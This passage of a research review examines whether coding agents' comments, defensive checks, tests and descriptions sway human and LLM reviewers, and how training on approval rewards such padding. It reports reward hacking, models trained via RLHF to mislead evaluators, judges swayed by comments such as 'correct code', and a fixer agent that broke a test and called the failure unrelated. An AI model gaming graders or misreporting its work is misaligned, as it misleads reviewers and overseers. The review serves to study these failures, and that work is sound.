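| Devin | 79.5% | 36.9% | 54.0% |
| Codex | 31.3% | 95.8% | 88.5% |
| All five | 70.4% | 45.6% | 58.0% |

The lower acceptance rate for pull requests with good messages in the bottom row seems to reflect differences between agents rather than an effect of the messages. Codex had the lowest share of good messages and by far the highest acceptance rate, so it raises the average for pull requests with poorer messages. Devin had the highest share of good messages and a low acceptance rate. For the other three agents combined, acceptance was nearly the same with high-quality messages (47.9%) as with the rest (49.8%).

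The same thing could happen with tests. If Codex included them less often than Copilot did, tests would appear to reduce acceptance even if reviewers ignored them. Nachuma and Zibran's model does adjust for the agent, which may be why they found no negative association.

Differences between projects and tasks can also make tests look like a cause of rejection. A project with strict reviewers may require tests and also reject more changes. A change to the login system needs tests and draws more objections than a documentation fix, which needs none. Researchers can adjust for some of these differences, but they can't see every standard that a project applies.

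A merge may not involve a separate reviewer. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found that the same account submitted and merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests and 57.6% of merged human ones. In their statistical model for agents' pull requests, facts about the submitter, including whether the same account did both, accounted for 76% of the explanatory power, while features of the description, such as its length, accounted for about 0.4%.

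Some of those submitters will have read the code carefully before merging it, and others won't have looked at all. Unless they leave a comment, the record doesn't show which they did. A tidy description may have reassured them, or they may have planned to merge the change from the start.

A result can even reverse depending on how researchers classify the developer who invoked the agent. Agarwal and colleagues found that this developer was the only one to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, while 21.5% of human-written ones had no independent examination. Agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's if the developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

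A merge isn't necessarily lasting approval either. Luo and colleagues cite work by Oukhay and colleagues, who found that over-engineering was a leading reason developers later reverted agent-written code. Those changes had already passed whatever review they received. The unnecessary parts may have helped the changes pass, or reviewers may have overlooked those parts or decided they weren't worth arguing about.

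### Do reviewers respond more kindly to agents?

Review comments show reviewers' reactions more directly. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' code was more redundant than people's, but reviewers' comments on it showed fewer signs of anger or disgust.

The researchers measured redundancy with a model that represents each function as a list of numbers, so that functions that do similar things get similar lists. They compared every new function in a pull request with the functions already in the project and scored the pull request by its closest match. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, which suggests that agents more often rewrote something the project already had.

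The researchers then used another model to label the emotions in human reviewers' comments, most of which were neutral. Comments on agents' pull requests scored higher for neutrality and joy, but also for sadness, while those on people's scored higher for anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Huang and colleagues propose that plausible-looking code leads reviewers to relax and miss the duplication.

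The data don't link redundancy to reviewers' emotions closely enough to show that these traits win approval. The redundancy scores come from 617 pull requests to a single project, crewAI, while the emotion scores come from 3,858 pull requests across many Python projects. The study doesn't check whether the more redundant pull requests received kinder comments. It also reports no significance test for the emotions, and the emotion model was trained on general English, so it may misclassify technical remarks.

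Even if the difference in tone is real, it has other possible explanations. A reviewer may see no point in getting angry with a machine, or may write just "rename this variable" to an agent but send a colleague a longer and more emotional reply. Duplicated code also isn't a superficial quality signal, because it doesn't make a change look careful. A reviewer who misses it may not know that the older function exists.

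Other evidence suggests that agents' code doesn't always get an easier review. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. This could mean the reviewers examined AI-generated code more closely, or that the code took more attempts to get right. But Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' pull requests overall. Both results could hold if people merge many agent pull requests without comment but discuss the rest at greater length.

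### What reviewers say about their own judgement

In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, most reviewers reported less initial trust in AI-written changes, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving them. When part of a change is probably fine but they can't verify it in time, 19.4% of respondents said they usually block approval of human-written changes until someone resolves the question, compared with 43.9% for AI-written ones.

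When reviewing complicated logic, 65.0% of respondents said they run or inspect the tests if AI wrote the change, compared with 52.1% if a human wrote it. More also said they rewrite part of the logic themselves to check it (20.5% compared with 11.1%). When respondents ranked eight review activities by the time they take, they placed reading the description lower and running the code higher for AI-written changes than for human-written ones.

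The respondents' answers suggest that reviewers discount signs of quality that agents can produce easily. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." Of the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 15.8% mentioned weak or misleading evidence such as shallow tests, and 27.2% mentioned unnecessary complexity, duplication or code that would be hard to maintain.

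Respondents were about as likely to say that the presence of tests or a clear description affects their initial trust in an AI-written change as in a human-written one. But fewer considered tests enough to justify approval when the change was AI-written. Including tests could therefore still earn an agent's change some initial trust, even from a reviewer who intends to check them.

In their companion paper from the same survey, Rahman and colleagues report that AI authorship alone doesn't lead reviewers to reject a change. Respondents wanted a limited scope, reasons tied to the project, checks beyond the automated ones, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. An agent can write the reasons, but a reviewer can ask questions to test whether the submitter understands them.

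People's reports may not match their behavior. Singh and colleagues told developers that AI had written a revision and found no statistically supported effect, and Rahman and colleagues describe the wider evidence on such labels as mixed. In a smaller study by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), telling 28 students that a language model had written some code made them put more effort into some kinds of checking. Reviewers may have become more suspicious without getting better at spotting wrong answers.

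Some practitioners have also written that they worry about reviewers being misled. Agarwal and colleagues built their theory of code review from a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads. One writer warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Another described senior developers approving code that follows the usual conventions but contains subtle bugs.

Agarwal and colleagues draw on such accounts to propose that clean, conventional code makes reviewers less suspicious, so they read less closely and miss more faults. They also propose that reviewers who already distrust AI-written code read it more closely, which takes longer but catches more faults. Seeing an agent give different answers to the same request may increase that distrust.

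The accounts show that these concerns are common, but not how often the effects occur. People who write about code review may have unusually strong opinions, and some sell review tools. AI may also have written some of the posts. A developer who blames polish for a missed bug can't easily know whether the bug would have been more obvious in a plainer version of the code.

### Can expertise, time and attention explain the disagreement?

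Reviewers' knowledge of the surrounding code could explain much of the difference in how they react to these traits. They can recognize a precaution as needless only if they know why the failure it guards against can't happen. Luo and colleagues gave their raters that knowledge. In an ordinary review, a maintainer who wrote the calling code may already have it, while a newcomer has to search for it. An unnecessary `None` check could therefore irritate the maintainer but reassure the newcomer.

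General experience is a less certain explanation. All the raters in Luo and colleagues' study were experienced, so the study can't show whether beginners would have been more impressed. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, neither years of programming nor years of reviewing significantly predicted how much less a person trusted AI-written changes. Practitioners also describe senior developers approving polished code with little scrutiny. Even a developer with twenty years' experience may not know a particular part of the system.

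Reviewers are less likely to use what they know when they are short of time, and many respondents to Newman and colleagues' survey felt pressure to hurry. A hurried maintainer may be able to work out that a guard is redundant, but take it as a sign of good code because checking would take ten minutes.

Reviewers' attention may also change with repeated exposure. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that individual reviewers approved more agent-written code over time and commented on it less. In Agarwal and colleagues' own data, however, the share of agent pull requests merged without any human review fell across projects. More people could be reviewing agents' work while each of them looks at it less closely. Reviewers could also be commenting less because the agents have improved.

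These explanations fit the evidence, but none of the studies above measures how comments, checks or tests affect reviewers' approval when the code's correctness is held fixed. An experiment could do this with four versions of the shop's `month_total` function. Two would have the bug that omits the last day of the month, and two would be correct. In each pair, one version would be plain and the other would have the comments, the `None` check and the mid-month test. Each reviewer would see one version and have either five minutes or an hour to decide whether to approve it.

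If the padding misled reviewers, they would approve the buggy version more often when it was padded, especially reviewers who had five minutes. If they disliked the padding, they would approve both padded versions less often. A useful test, such as one with an order on 31 March, should instead make reviewers more likely to approve the correct code and less likely to approve the buggy code.

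## Do these traits win approval from automated reviewers?

Many agent-written pull requests get their only recorded review from another AI system. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in popular GitHub projects. Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, AI agents alone reviewed 58.77%, both agents and people reviewed 31.09%, and people alone reviewed 10.14%.

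The agent-only group makes up only about 23% of all agent pull requests, because most agent pull requests had no recorded review. Maintainers may also have read some changes without leaving a comment. AI reviewers are prominent in these projects whoever writes the code. In projects with both agent and human pull requests, only AI reviewed 57.63% of the reviewed agent ones and 52.93% of the reviewed human ones. The AIDev data date from 2025, before the rise in human review that Agarwal and colleagues found by early 2026.

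AI review is rarer across GitHub as a whole. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found a recognisable AI review on 8.8% of 2.83 million agent pull requests, compared with about 35% in Duma and colleagues' sample. But the number grew from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third. In most cases the same product, usually Copilot, had both written and reviewed the code.

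Language models also judge code before any pull request exists. An agent system may generate several fixes and have an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs, choose one. Developers can use a judge's scores as rewards in training. A trait that sways the judge can therefore affect which code people see.

### The same program with a different comment

Researchers can easily test an LLM judge by changing how a program looks while keeping its behaviour fixed, but they have seldom done this with human reviewers. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, ran such a test on programs in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each language they took 200 problems from beginners' programming contests, each with one correct and one incorrect solution written by people. They removed the existing comments, made one of six edits, and asked six models whether each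 program was correct.

| Edit | Usual effect on the judges |
|---|---|
| Add the comment "correct code" | More lenient, the strongest such effect |
| Add a comment implying an expert author | Slightly more lenient, in some models |
| Replace variable names with random strings of 24 letters | More lenient in 80% of cases |
| Add a comment implying a beginner wrote the code | Stricter in 95% of cases |
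| Add comments describing the wrong task | Stricter in all but one case |
| Add a function that the program never uses | No consistent direction |

When the C++ programs carried the comment "correct code", Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 81.8% of the correct ones, up from 65.2%, but the share of wrong programs it caught fell from 79.3% to 63.5%. Here are the same results as approximate numbers of programs.

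| | Without the comment | With "correct code" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs passed, out of 200 | 130 | 164 |
| Wrong programs passed, out of 200 | 41 | 73 |
| Right verdicts, out of 400 | 289 | 291 |
| Share of passed programs that were correct | 76% | 69% |

The judge passed about 33 more correct programs and about 33 more wrong ones, so it had become more lenient. If it had become better at telling them apart, it would have passed more correct programs without also passing more wrong ones.

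The number of right verdicts barely changed because half the programs were correct. The same shift would have cut the judge's accuracy from 78% to 65% if nine in ten programs had been wrong, and raised it from 67% to 80% if nine in ten had been correct. So a lenient judge can score well on mostly correct code even though it misses more of the bugs.

Comments could also lead a reviewer to reject correct code. When comments described the wrong task, GPT-4o passed only 59.8% of the correct Java programs, down from 86.5%. Outdated comments might cause similar rejections in real projects.

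Random variable names can make judges more lenient, though most people would find such names a nuisance. This effect is therefore harder to explain as a response to apparent care. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges may treat long names as a sign of sophistication.

### Unused code and test cases

Of the changes tested in this experiment, the unused functions are most like redundant defensive checks, because both add code that never affects the result. With one unused function in each Python program, GPT-4o became stricter, passing 77.7% of correct programs, down from 84.7%, and catching 67.2% of wrong ones, up from 63.1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient, passing 81.6% of correct programs, up from 79.7%, and catching 56.8% of wrong ones, down from 63.5%.

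More padding had a clearer effect on Gemini, the only model tested this way. With eight unused functions added to each program, Gemini passed 89.3% of correct programs and caught only 46.7% of wrong ones. The padded programs were more than five times their original length, so length alone may explain the effect. The `None` check in `month_total` also never runs, but it is short and looks relevant, so a judge could well treat it differently.

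Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini to write test cases before judging the Python programs. This made it less vulnerable to the comments about the wrong task, but the comment "correct code" still raised the share of correct programs it passed by 8.1 percentage points and lowered the share of wrong ones it caught by 6.7. Writing test cases also reduced its average accuracy on the unedited programs from 71.6% to about 67%.

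All six judges date from 2024, and much stronger models have replaced them. The experiment shows how a superficial comment can mislead a judge, but its figures don't show how often that happens now.

### Claims about the code in 2026 experiments

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect program for the same problem. They left both programs unchanged but added a note to the prompt describing each one, such as calling the first a refined revision and the second an unrefined draft. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, chose the correct program.

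| Note about the first program | Accuracy when the first was correct | Accuracy when the second was correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| Refined for clarity and correctness | 76.7% | 65.5% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 76.4% | 66.9% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% |

The "refined" and "confident" notes made the judge more likely to favor the first program, whether or not it was correct. The "highly detailed" note, which claimed length rather than quality, made the judge less likely to favor it. These notes resemble claims in a pull request description.

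Confidence had the same effect when the judge had to choose which of two tests had the correct expected output. Adding a note that the first answer had a confident tone raised the judge's accuracy from 58.4% to 65.3% when that answer's test was right, and lowered it from 71.1% to 60.4% when the test was wrong.

Qwen3-4B is far weaker than the models behind leading review products, and one general-purpose Qwen setup gave a usable verdict on only about 44% of inputs. But the notes also affected an OpenAI GPT model, whose accuracy in choosing tests fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when a note said the correct answer came with "rich formatting and engaging trivia".

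### Comments, explanations and reward models

*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compares newer models with 73 experienced programmers. Its data include 765 pairs of Python programs that differ in how heavily they are commented, and other pairs that differ in complexity, modularity or readability.

The models' stated preferences poorly predicted which programs they chose. The researchers asked each model to choose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between two programs that fitted those descriptions. Across all four traits, the two choices matched only 25% of the time for GPT-5 mini, 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35% for Gemini 3 Flash, all below the 50% expected by chance. Claude also kept the same preference in only 35% of cases when the researchers swapped the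 order of the options.

On a six-point preference scale, GPT-5 mini's ratings were further from the programmers' average for commenting than for any other trait. The programmers also disagreed with one another, by nearly two points on average. These measures show the size of the disagreement but not whether the models preferred more comments or fewer. They suggest that a model's stated opinion of heavy commenting is a poor guide to how it will judge a heavily commented program.

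The direction of the effect is clearer for explanations outside the code. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with choices developers had made while using AI tools. In chat, judges favoured longer explanations of the code, even though the prompt told them to ignore length, while developers favoured shorter ones. When the task was to edit existing code, judges gave less weight than developers to how clear and explicit the code was.

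These findings are correlations between choices and traits that another model had scored, so longer explanations may have come with something else the judges liked. The paper also includes one edit where the developer chose the version with more comments and less protection against errors, while the judge chose the other. This single example is consistent with judges rewarding defensive code.

Reward models, which are trained to score outputs by predicted approval, were also unreliable guides to developers' choices. The two that Mittal and colleagues tested, both small and older, agreed with developers between 45.8% and 60.8% of the time, depending on the task.

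*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested a much wider range of reward models on about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages. Apart from judging whether a program worked, existing models had limited ability to choose the better one on qualities such as readability, security or speed. A model that judges readability poorly can't be trusted to mark down needless comments and checks, but it doesn't necessarily reward them.

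None of these 2026 studies adds redundant checks or extra tests to otherwise identical code, so they don't show how current judges would treat the padded `month_total`. A current model can recognise needless precautions when asked to, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for Luo and colleagues, but a judge asked only whether a change is good may not check for them.

### When a review makes correct code worse

Products that review pull requests also write comments, which another agent may then act on. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), from the AI company Imbue, describes an experiment with three agents working in turn. An implementer attempted a real bug fix from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, a reviewer commented on the change, and a fixer responded to the comments. The fixer could not see the tests that Imbue used for scoring.

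In one case, Claude Opus correctly repaired how the web browser qutebrowser reads colour values. The review tool Vet pointed out that the change had no regression tests, which catch a bug if it returns. Claude Sonnet, acting as the fixer, added some, but it also rewrote the rounding calculation and broke an existing test. It reported that the failure was unrelated to the changes and finished the job.

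The reviewer's request was reasonable, but the fixer caused damage by doing more than the comment asked. Imbue ran the review on 15 changes that already passed every test, and only one got worse. Across the wider set of tasks, the average score did not change significantly, and some reviews helped. In a change to the server-management tool Ansible, every fixer setup used the review to repair a fault the implementer had left.

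Longer review comments made the weaker fixer, Sonnet, more likely to overreach. It changed an average of 46 lines with the reviewer's full reasoning and 19 with a summary. In another Ansible task, Sonnet changed four lines of source code when given the summary, and the score stayed the same. When given the full comments, it restructured eight files, and the number of passing tests fell from 16 out of 17 to eight. Opus changed about the same amount of code with either kind of comment. Telling the fixer it could skip issues it wasn't confident about prevented Sonnet's worst failures.

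The reviewer raised issues with eight of the 15 changes that passed every test, and for six of those eight it asked for more tests. An implementer could avoid that objection by including tests from the start. Vet might have rejected an empty test, such as one that only checks its own mock, but the experiment did not include one.

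## How does rewarding approval teach a model these traits?

A model can learn to satisfy reviewers without having any information about them. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score from the grader, which may be a set of tests, a person or another model. If extra comments or checks raise the score even slightly, the model will write more of them, whether or not they improve the code.

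### How a missed bug becomes a reward

Suppose reviewers approve 90% of changes in which they notice no bug and 10% of changes in which they notice one. These figures are invented to show the mechanism. If reviewers notice 40% of bugs, they approve buggy code 58% of the time:

*0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 90% = 58%*

Now suppose padding makes bugs harder to spot, so that reviewers notice only 25% of them:

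*0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 90% = 70%*

The padding raised approval by 12 percentage points without fixing anything. Fixing the bug would have raised it by 32 points, from 58% to 90%. Training therefore favours the fix whenever the model can find it, and favours padding when the model can't find the bug and has no better way to raise its score.

The result changes if reviewers dislike padding. In the last column of this table, they approve 85% instead of 90% of padded changes in which they notice no bug. The bottom row assumes that 30% of all changes contain a bug.

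| | Plain code | Padded, reviewers don't mind | Padded, reviewers mildly dislike it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs noticed | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| Correct code approved | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Buggy code approved | 58% | 70% | 66% |
| All code approved | 80.4% | 84.0% | 79.4% |

If reviewers mildly dislike padding, a gain of 3.6 points becomes a loss of one point, because the padding now lowers approval of all the correct code. The developers in Luo and colleagues' blind ratings disliked needless precautions much more strongly than this, so training on their approval would probably discourage such precautions. Padding is more likely to raise approval on hard tasks, where more of the code is wrong and reviewers can't easily tell which parts are needless.

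### From choices to scores

People can't rate every attempt in a long training run, so developers often train a reward model to predict their choices. A common method shows people two answers to the same request and records which they prefer. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these choices into scores:

*P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))*

Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the choices. Suppose two versions of a function differ only in their padding, and people choose the padded one 60 times out of 100. The padded version's score would then be higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If people chose a correct program over a buggy one 80 times out of 100, the gap would be ln(80/20), or about 1.39. Padding would therefore add a little under a third as much to the score as correctness.

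If the reward model applies the same bonus everywhere, padding adds 0.41 to the score on every task, including tasks where people would have preferred the plain version. Because padding always scores higher, the coding model's best strategy is to pad all of its code rather than 60% of it.

Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. At the best trade-off between score and penalty, training multiplies the odds of padding by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If people's preference stays the same, a model that padded 20% of its code before training would pad 27% with a β of 1, but 94% with a β of 0.1.

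*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) greatly amplified a slight bias towards longer answers in the preference data. It also argues that correcting one bias can redirect training towards others, and that flattery and a confident tone are the most likely to replace length. By the same logic, a penalty on comments might lead an agent to write overconfident pull request descriptions.

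A reward model can even favour traits that people don't. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness in written answers. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The study didn't cover code, but automated judges of code also have biases.

Such models remain in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, combines a Bradley–Terry reward model with a length penalty and warns that a higher score doesn't always mean a better response.

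### The objections reviewers don't raise

Code review may add another bias. A reviewer who spots a missing check has good reason to comment, because the omission can crash the program. A needless check seldom does visible harm, and the reviewer has to read the callers to confirm that it is needless, so many reviewers will let it pass.

Suppose reviewers comment on half of the necessary checks that are missing and on 5% of the needless checks that are present. An agent must decide whether to include a check that has a 20% chance of being necessary. If the agent leaves it out, the chance of a complaint is 20% × 50%, or 10%. If the agent includes it, the chance is 80% × 5%, or 4%. Training that penalises complaints will teach the agent to include such checks, even though they are needless four times out of five.

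These numbers are also invented, and published counts of review comments don't provide real ones. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, sorted comments on agents' pull requests into categories. One category covers problems with detecting invalid values, but it doesn't separate missing checks from needless ones.

Human reviewers do sometimes ask for code to be removed. *How Do Developers Use Code Suggestions in Pull Request Reviews?* (2025) found that reviewers often justified their suggestions by citing redundancy, wordiness or needless complexity. *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews* (2024) lists 43 improvements that removed unnecessary code, including 24 that removed unused code and 13 that removed duplication. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026), about 10% of the analysed review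 comments on agents' pull requests asked the agent to undo or abandon something. These figures don't refute the argument about checks, because unused and duplicated code is easier to spot than a check that can never be triggered.

When people revise code, they tend to add to it. *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements Based on Stack Overflow Answer Edits* (2025) found that revisions to code on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, added branches and exception handling more often than they removed them. The people who checked the revisions judged some of these defensive additions to be improvements. A model trained on such revisions could learn that better code has more checks without learning when a check is needed.

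Reviewers often leave no comments for a model to learn from. Of the 6,819 merged agent pull requests that Cynthia and colleagues studied, only 1,501 (22%) had any review comments, and people accepted about 74% without modifying them. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) also found no explicit reviewer feedback on 67.9% of the rejected pull requests it examined.

When reviewers leave no comments, a developer who wants to train a model on these records has only their decisions, and rewarding a merge credits every line of the change equally. If a reviewer approves a good bug fix that includes three useless code comments, the model is rewarded for those comments too. Tests that return only a pass or a fail cause the same difficulty, which Cao and He (2026) describe in *ExecuCritic* as a credit assignment problem.

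Equal credit doesn't by itself teach a model to pad. The comments also share the blame when a reviewer rejects a change, and over many changes the credit and blame cancel out unless padding is correlated with approval. That correlation can be accidental. If an agent comments most heavily on routine tasks, and reviewers approve routine changes most often, heavy commenting will be correlated with approval even if the comments don't influence reviewers. Comparing several attempts at the same task removes this particular error.

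Acceptance also depends on things other than the code. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) examined 66,329 interactions at a large technology company and found that accepted suggestions tended to involve developers and projects with higher past acceptance rates. They were also associated with older versions of the code editor, which are unlikely to have improved the suggestions.

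### What toolmakers have published

How much this matters depends on how much of a model's training uses approval as a reward. According to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of the field, the most faithful reward for generating code comes from running it, wherever tests or a compiler are available. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) is therefore too broad in calling code review the reward signal that trains code generators. Some systems add a preference score but count it only if the code works, which limits the reward a convincing wrong answer can get.

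GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes the most direct reported case of training that produced surplus comments. GitHub says an early version of its model for completing code as a programmer types, trained by reinforcement learning, favoured longer completions and added too many comments. The company called this "reward hacking", meaning that the model raised its score without doing what the designers wanted, and responded by penalising unnecessary commentary.

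The reward was meant to measure quality, relevance and helpfulness, but GitHub doesn't explain which part of it the model exploited by adding comments. The case shows that a reward designed to make code helpful can produce padding, but not that human approval caused the padding.

Rewarding acceptance itself can have the opposite effect. GitHub found that focusing on acceptance rate could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Years earlier, Mozannar et al. (2023) had shown that using acceptance as a reward could favour partial completions over complete ones. Developers can find more to object to in a long suggestion than in half a line, which they can approve at a glance.

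Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, shows how the size of the reward affects such behaviour. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is:

*0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25*

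Under the simplified reward, the model gains by making a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. But under the simplified reward, an accepted suggestion earns the full 0.75 even if it contains a useless comment.

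Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses and can produce an updated model every five hours. Jackson and colleagues report that in a test on users, the agent's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. They also report that the reward didn't penalize Composer for code it hadn't written, so the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. An agent rewarded for avoiding complaints can therefore learn to avoid risky edits instead of adding safeguards.

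Training on reviewed code can cause problems even without an explicit reward. GitHub first trained a model that suggests a programmer's next edit on its own pull requests. The model tended not to edit unfinished code and often suggested nothing. Pull requests show the finished change but not the edits the author tried and abandoned, and they contain almost no examples where the right action was to leave the code alone. GitHub later added a reward based on scores from a large reasoning model, which grades suggestions for correctness and for how easy the displayed changes are to read.

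Records from the editor can supply some of the detail that a merge decision misses. In principle, they could show a developer accepting a function and then deleting its comments. *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (Dong, 2024) describes how Augment Code trained a reward model on the sequence of changes developers made as they worked, using data from its own staff and users who had opted in. On the company's internal benchmark, the gain was similar to that from doubling the model's size.

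OpenAI has said less about its rewards. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, a podcast interview, the researcher Hanson Wang says that much of the work on codex-1 went into matching the taste of professional engineers. Product lead Alexander Embiricos gives examples such as writing good pull request descriptions, keeping a consistent style, and showing that the code was tested well. The agent can cite the commands it ran and their output, including failures. If a grader reads only the description and doesn't check this output, it could reward a convincing claim instead of real evidence.

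The automated checks used in training can also be biased towards caution. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI designs its training-time checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if this causes false alarms. They warn that a model trained too hard against such checks may produce "overly cautious or stylised outputs", though they don't report that this has happened. They treat training the reviewer that OpenAI ships to users as a separate task.

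AI reviewers can also learn from approval, which affects the feedback they give coding agents. Atlassian trained a filter for AI review comments on about 53,000 past comments. CodeRabbit, which makes a review tool, argues that training on thumbs-up reactions would favour praise and minor formatting complaints over serious design concerns, though it offers no data.

### An experiment with human evaluators

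*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known test of this mechanism. The researchers trained a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, on programming puzzles from the APPS benchmark and asked people to judge programs it wrote before and after training.

The researchers didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model for code. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each puzzle. Passing these tests correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The program's correctness correlated less strongly with human verdicts (0.49).

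The evaluators were ten students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and didn't know which version of the model had written it. After training, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators' verdicts were wrong 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%. On puzzles that both versions of the model got wrong, evaluators approved 47.9% of the trained model's programs, up from 29.6% before training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

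The trained model's incorrect programs had a more tangled structure and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that make code easier to follow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. For one puzzle, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator's tests revealed errors in the original model's program immediately and missed those in the trained model's. This differs from gaining approval through neat comments and a reassuring description, and the experiment provides little evidence on whether those work.

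The trained model also wrote fewer lines that might crash on an edge case, such as reading past the end of a list, a change closer to defensive code. Evaluators often looked for such lines first, so the model's wrong programs had fewer easily spotted signs of error. Code that avoids a real crash isn't superficial, but it can make a program seem more reliable than it is.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained a model to pass all the tests for each puzzle. Its correctness improved, and its wrong programs misled people far less often. This suggests that the narrow reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused much of the problem.

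*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reported serious flaws in the experiment. The experiment's other half had trained models to answer questions about long stories, but the software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story. With the full text, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy after training rose to 72%, compared with about 50% in the original.

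Chandna and colleagues then reintroduced the missing-text problems but kept the newer model. Accuracy fell back to near chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell didn't return, so the missing text can't explain the whole difference. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators can't check everything either, but the original paper doesn't mention the missing text.

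The programming half had similar problems. The software shortened roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. That limit may have pushed the model towards dense code, which would explain the loss of readability even if rewarding approval had no effect. If the control had the same limit, that is evidence against the limit being the full explanation. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the programming training or the human evaluations, so they neither confirmed nor overturned the programming result. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that training on users' feedback has already had this effect in real products.

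A newer experiment looked at defensive code directly, but used an automated grader instead of human reviewers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave models different beliefs about which coding style a grader rewarded, including whether it rewarded `try`/`except` blocks. Models already trained to exploit their graders changed their style more than the original models did.

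## What else could cause these traits, and are they aimed at the reviewer?

A model could pick up all of these traits without being influenced by anyone's approval. It might learn them from its training text or by passing automatic tests, or it might be following instructions. It might also add checks because it has read only part of the project. Each of these causes should produce a different pattern.

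| Possible cause | What we should then see | What it explains poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Training on automatic tests | Caught exceptions and default values, which can turn a crash into a pass | Comments and descriptions, which tests don't read |
| Tutorial-style text | The traits in models that have had no reinforcement learning | Large differences between models trained on similar text |
| Requests for robust, well-documented code | The traits wherever people ask for them | The same traits where nobody asked |
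| Uncertainty about the project | Fewer checks once the agent knows the relevant facts | Checks that remain after it has read those facts |
| Rewarded approval | Padding where reviewers can see it but can't easily judge the code | Traits that reviewers dislike or never see |

These causes can combine. A model could copy a habit from tutorials, for example, and then keep it because it helps on tests.

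### How a swallowed exception can pass a test

Programmers who complain about needless error handling often blame training on automatic tests. They argue that tests nearly always detect a crash but can miss a wrong value, so models learn to avoid crashing.

```python
def count_shipped(orders):
    shipped = 0
    for order in orders:
        try:
            if order.parcel.status == "shipped":
                shipped += 1
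        except Exception:
            pass
    return shipped
```

Unpacked orders have no parcel, and reading the status of a missing parcel raises an exception. The model overlooked this, but the `try` block makes the function skip those orders, which happens to be right, so the test passes. Without the block, the function would crash and fail the test.

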